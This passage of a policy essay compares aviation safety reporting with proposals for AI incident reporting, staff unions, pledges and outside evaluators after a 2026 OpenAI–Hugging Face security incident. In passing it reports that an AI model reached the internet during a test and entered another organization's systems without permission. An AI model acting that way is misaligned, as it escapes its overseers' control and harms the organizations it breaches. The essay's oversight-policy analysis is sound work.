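Congress would have to create this agency and give it power to demand records and interviews. The staff organization would not need to be a recognized union if the agency copied the NTSB's rules, which require technical expertise and a connection to the accident. Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) asked Congress for its own investigation and stronger independent oversight. The Los Angeles Times reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that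 California sued the company in November. Lawsuits can uncover documents, but they also give employees a reason to say as little as possible.

### The SAFE proposal

On August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a reporting system partly inspired by NASA's. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the plan.

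Members would have to report when an AI system entered another organization's systems without permission or exposed confidential information, and would also have to report certain near misses. They would warn affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A public factual report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

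Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and identified seven dimensions on which such systems differ. Applying these to ASRS and the SAFE draft shows how far apart they are:

| Dimension | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find hazards in aviation | Find recurring security failures and recommend controls |
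| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to NASA | Mainly organizations, to a new body representing the AI industry and others |
| Type of incident | Almost any safety problem | Security incidents involving AI agents |
| Harm required | None, and accidents get no immunity | Actual breaches and some near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Members agree to report |
| Anonymity | NASA removes the reporter's name | Confidential first report, sometimes followed by a public one |
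| Afterward | Alerts and a public database | Joint analysis and shared security advice |

The most important difference is who reports. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. Under SAFE, a laboratory would normally decide whether an event met the definition, and an employee who disagreed would have no obvious way to report it. SAFE could fix this by accepting reports from individuals and checking them against the company's own.

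Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who once reported an airspace mistake to NASA, makes the related criticism in CircleID that SAFE has no public body in NASA's role. SAFE would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants reports to stay confidential and their lessons to be public by default, and does not want the company involved to decide alone what is safe to publish.

An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's ASRS and compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder. But ASRS relies on people's accounts, so agent logs are more like the airlines' flight data programs. An AI reporting system needs both logs and people's accounts. If an agent reached the internet during a test, the logs can show when it happened, but investigators would have to ask the people who noticed why they let the test continue.

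OpenAI's public reports on Hugging Face came out well within SAFE's 30-day and 90-day limits, so the proposal might have made little difference after the attack. It could have helped more in May or June if the early warnings had counted as near misses and an analyst had recognized the danger.

### Definitions and immunity

Aviation has a settled definition of an accident, which covers deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage to the aircraft, including on test flights. AI has no equivalent definition, and the wording can decide whether a law applies. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced after the Hugging Face incident, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). But TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that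 covered incidents generally must happen outside structured testing, so the break-in that helped inspire the bill might not qualify. The SAFE draft is better on this point because it requires a report even if someone believed that the environment was simulated.

Another bill, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "accident", "hazard" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, expects a difficult political fight over the definitions. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recommends that governments start with security incidents, which they have long experience collecting. This is practical, but it could leave out cases where a model gives dangerous medical advice without having been hacked.

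Companies also fear lawsuits. McGregor says an honest written account of an AI failure is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want, so the companies that know the most are reluctant to write one. The SAFE draft offers no legal protection. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, one critic says reporting could invite litigation, while a representative of the nonprofit Future Society says a well-designed system would reduce the risk by helping companies show that they had acted reasonably. Both could be right, because whether a record helps or hurts a company in court depends on whether the company made repairs quickly or ignored warnings.

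The FAA protects individuals who make honest mistakes, but the airline can still be liable to victims. Congress could do the same for AI by protecting the engineer who files a report and leaving the company's liability unchanged. It would not have to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, which a reader who commented on Accascina's article doubted lawmakers would do. The engineer has more to fear from the employer than from the government, so the protection would have to cover dismissal and lawsuits over confidentiality. Congress could also keep an investigator's analysis out of damages cases, as it does with NTSB accident reports.

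The same reader noted that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report, while an AI regulator sees mostly what companies choose to reveal. This makes reports from staff more valuable in AI than in aviation.

### What staff could copy without a new agency

**Technical committees** would need no new law. Researchers from several laboratories could write proposals on how to isolate dangerous tests, what logs to keep and when to stop an experiment. Secrecy would limit these researchers more than it limits pilots, because much of what they know is a trade secret, while pilots at different airlines often fly the same type of aircraft and can discuss its faults. The committees would also need money and time off work for their members, which ALPA gets through dues and agreements with airlines.

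**Joint review of confidential reports** could begin at one laboratory. The company, its staff and an outside evaluator could each appoint a member to a committee like an airline's, with the evaluator in the FAA's place. If an OpenAI employee had reported the message board in May, such a committee could have asked whether other teams had seen one and told the on-call staff what to look for. The evaluator could not grant legal immunity, but the company could promise in a contract not to punish staff for honest reports. US labor law bars companies from controlling staff committees that negotiate over working conditions, so a committee that management set up should probably keep to technical matters.

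Peer support is easy to copy, but it would do less for safety in AI laboratories than in aviation. Researchers have no license to lose by seeing a psychiatrist, so they lack the pilot's main reason to hide an illness. They do need confidential advice on what they may tell outsiders. Many US bar associations run ethics hotlines for lawyers, and a similar service might have helped the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after their contacts with an outside organization.

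**The right to refuse** is on the list of demands at DeepMind. A company could grant it by contract, or a legislature could require it. It would let researchers follow their conscience, but managers could give the work to someone else, as early airlines did when a pilot turned down a trip. The power to stop a dangerous test would do more for safety. OpenAI's on-call staff apparently had that power on June 27 and chose not to use it. A laboratory could set conditions under which staff must stop a test, and promise not to penalize anyone for stopping one unnecessarily.

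### Would organized staff want more caution?

The first argument for a union is that staff learn of risks early. Andrias writes that people who build AI "can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can", and OpenAI's team noticed the message board about six weeks before the attack. But staff also let the evaluation continue, so early knowledge does not guarantee good judgment. A stronger argument is that a union lasts, so it can pay people to follow up a warning after the person who gave it has left.

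*Unions for AI safety?*, an older online post, adds that a union covering several laboratories could slow work at all of them at once. Some commenters thought staff might want to go faster. One had spoken to a couple of people at laboratories and recalled that researchers had left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too cautious. A participant in a similar discussion, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, had the impression from a few conversations that staff worried less about safety than their managers did.

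These are impressions from a handful of conversations, and opinions may have changed. More than 1,200 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by July 30, 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but the letter's signers are not a random sample. An anonymous survey at each laboratory would answer the question much better, and organizers should run one before assuming that a union would favor caution.

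The person who proposed the union replied that staff need not be more cautious than managers, because a company that has to bargain with a union would probably be more careful than one whose managers decide alone. That is plausible if the union bargains over safety, but the union could drop a safety demand in return for more pay. In the other discussion, a participant argued that owners keep most of the profit from a risky release, while workers without stock share only the danger. This argument applies much better to low-paid contractors than to researchers, many of whom own stock.

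Another objection is that one company's restraint helps its rivals. Axios reports that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. A union with members at several companies would reduce this problem, but it would probably have none at Chinese laboratories. Pilots avoided much of the problem by campaigning for rules that applied to all their employers. Part 117 limits duty hours at every US passenger airline, so no airline loses business to a US competitor that keeps its pilots on duty longer. An AI union would probably achieve more by lobbying for common rules than by slowing one laboratory, though it could still press its own employer for cheap improvements such as better monitoring of tests.

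Critics also say that unions serve their members. A participant in the second discussion compared AI workers with fossil fuel workers, police and longshoremen, whose unions' interests often differ from the public's, and expected an AI union to want aggressive commercialization. The DeepMind organizers' main demands are evidence against this, since meeting them could lose Google contracts and would not raise anyone's pay. But a union's later members may want different things from its founders. ALPA, for example, changed its position on the retirement age as younger pilots gained influence.

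Self-interest could also lead an AI union to favor caution. Researchers who fear that AI will replace them would benefit from limits on automated AI research, and those limits might also make AI easier to control. The public would then need evidence from independent researchers to judge whether the limits improve safety, as it does with ALPA's campaign for two pilots in every cockpit.

### Options that need no bargaining rights

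Staff could form a professional association instead. A participant in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* proposed one modeled on the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which scientists from the US atomic bomb project helped found in 1945. It could accept members, including supervisors, from any company or country without winning a majority vote at any company. It could also run the technical committees. Members would lack the protections of a union contract, but the participant thought firing them would attract public scrutiny.

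An association would also have less protection from antitrust law than a union. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineers' ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. An AI association could publish safety standards and testify to legislatures, but an agreement among its members to withhold their work could lead to a lawsuit.

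Some advocates want researchers to sign a pledge that takes effect only if enough colleagues also sign. In one version, they would resign if their company crossed a stated line. In another, people at all the leading laboratories would stop work on more capable models for a few months. A trusted third party would keep the names secret and publish only the number of signatures. Researchers could then see how many colleagues agree with them before taking a risk.

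The hardest part is deciding what should trigger the pledge. If the trigger is vague, the company can deny that it has been met. If it covers only an obvious disaster, people may resign too late to help. Employers would also doubt that researchers would give up their stock, and researchers on visas might be unable to take part. A temporary stoppage seems better than mass resignation, which would remove the most worried people and leave the others in charge. But a stoppage might not have the legal protection of an ordinary strike, because it would aim to protect the public rather than improve working conditions.

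Placing outside evaluators in the laboratories would be the quickest option, since METR has already done this work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, they could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack because the company had deactivated it and locked it away.

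Outside evaluators do not hold stock options whose value depends on the next release, and they can compare several companies. But they know less than the staff about daily work, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. A law could give evaluators a permanent right of access and let them choose whom to interview. It should also protect employees who answer their questions, because even evaluators with access will learn little if staff fear being fired for talking.
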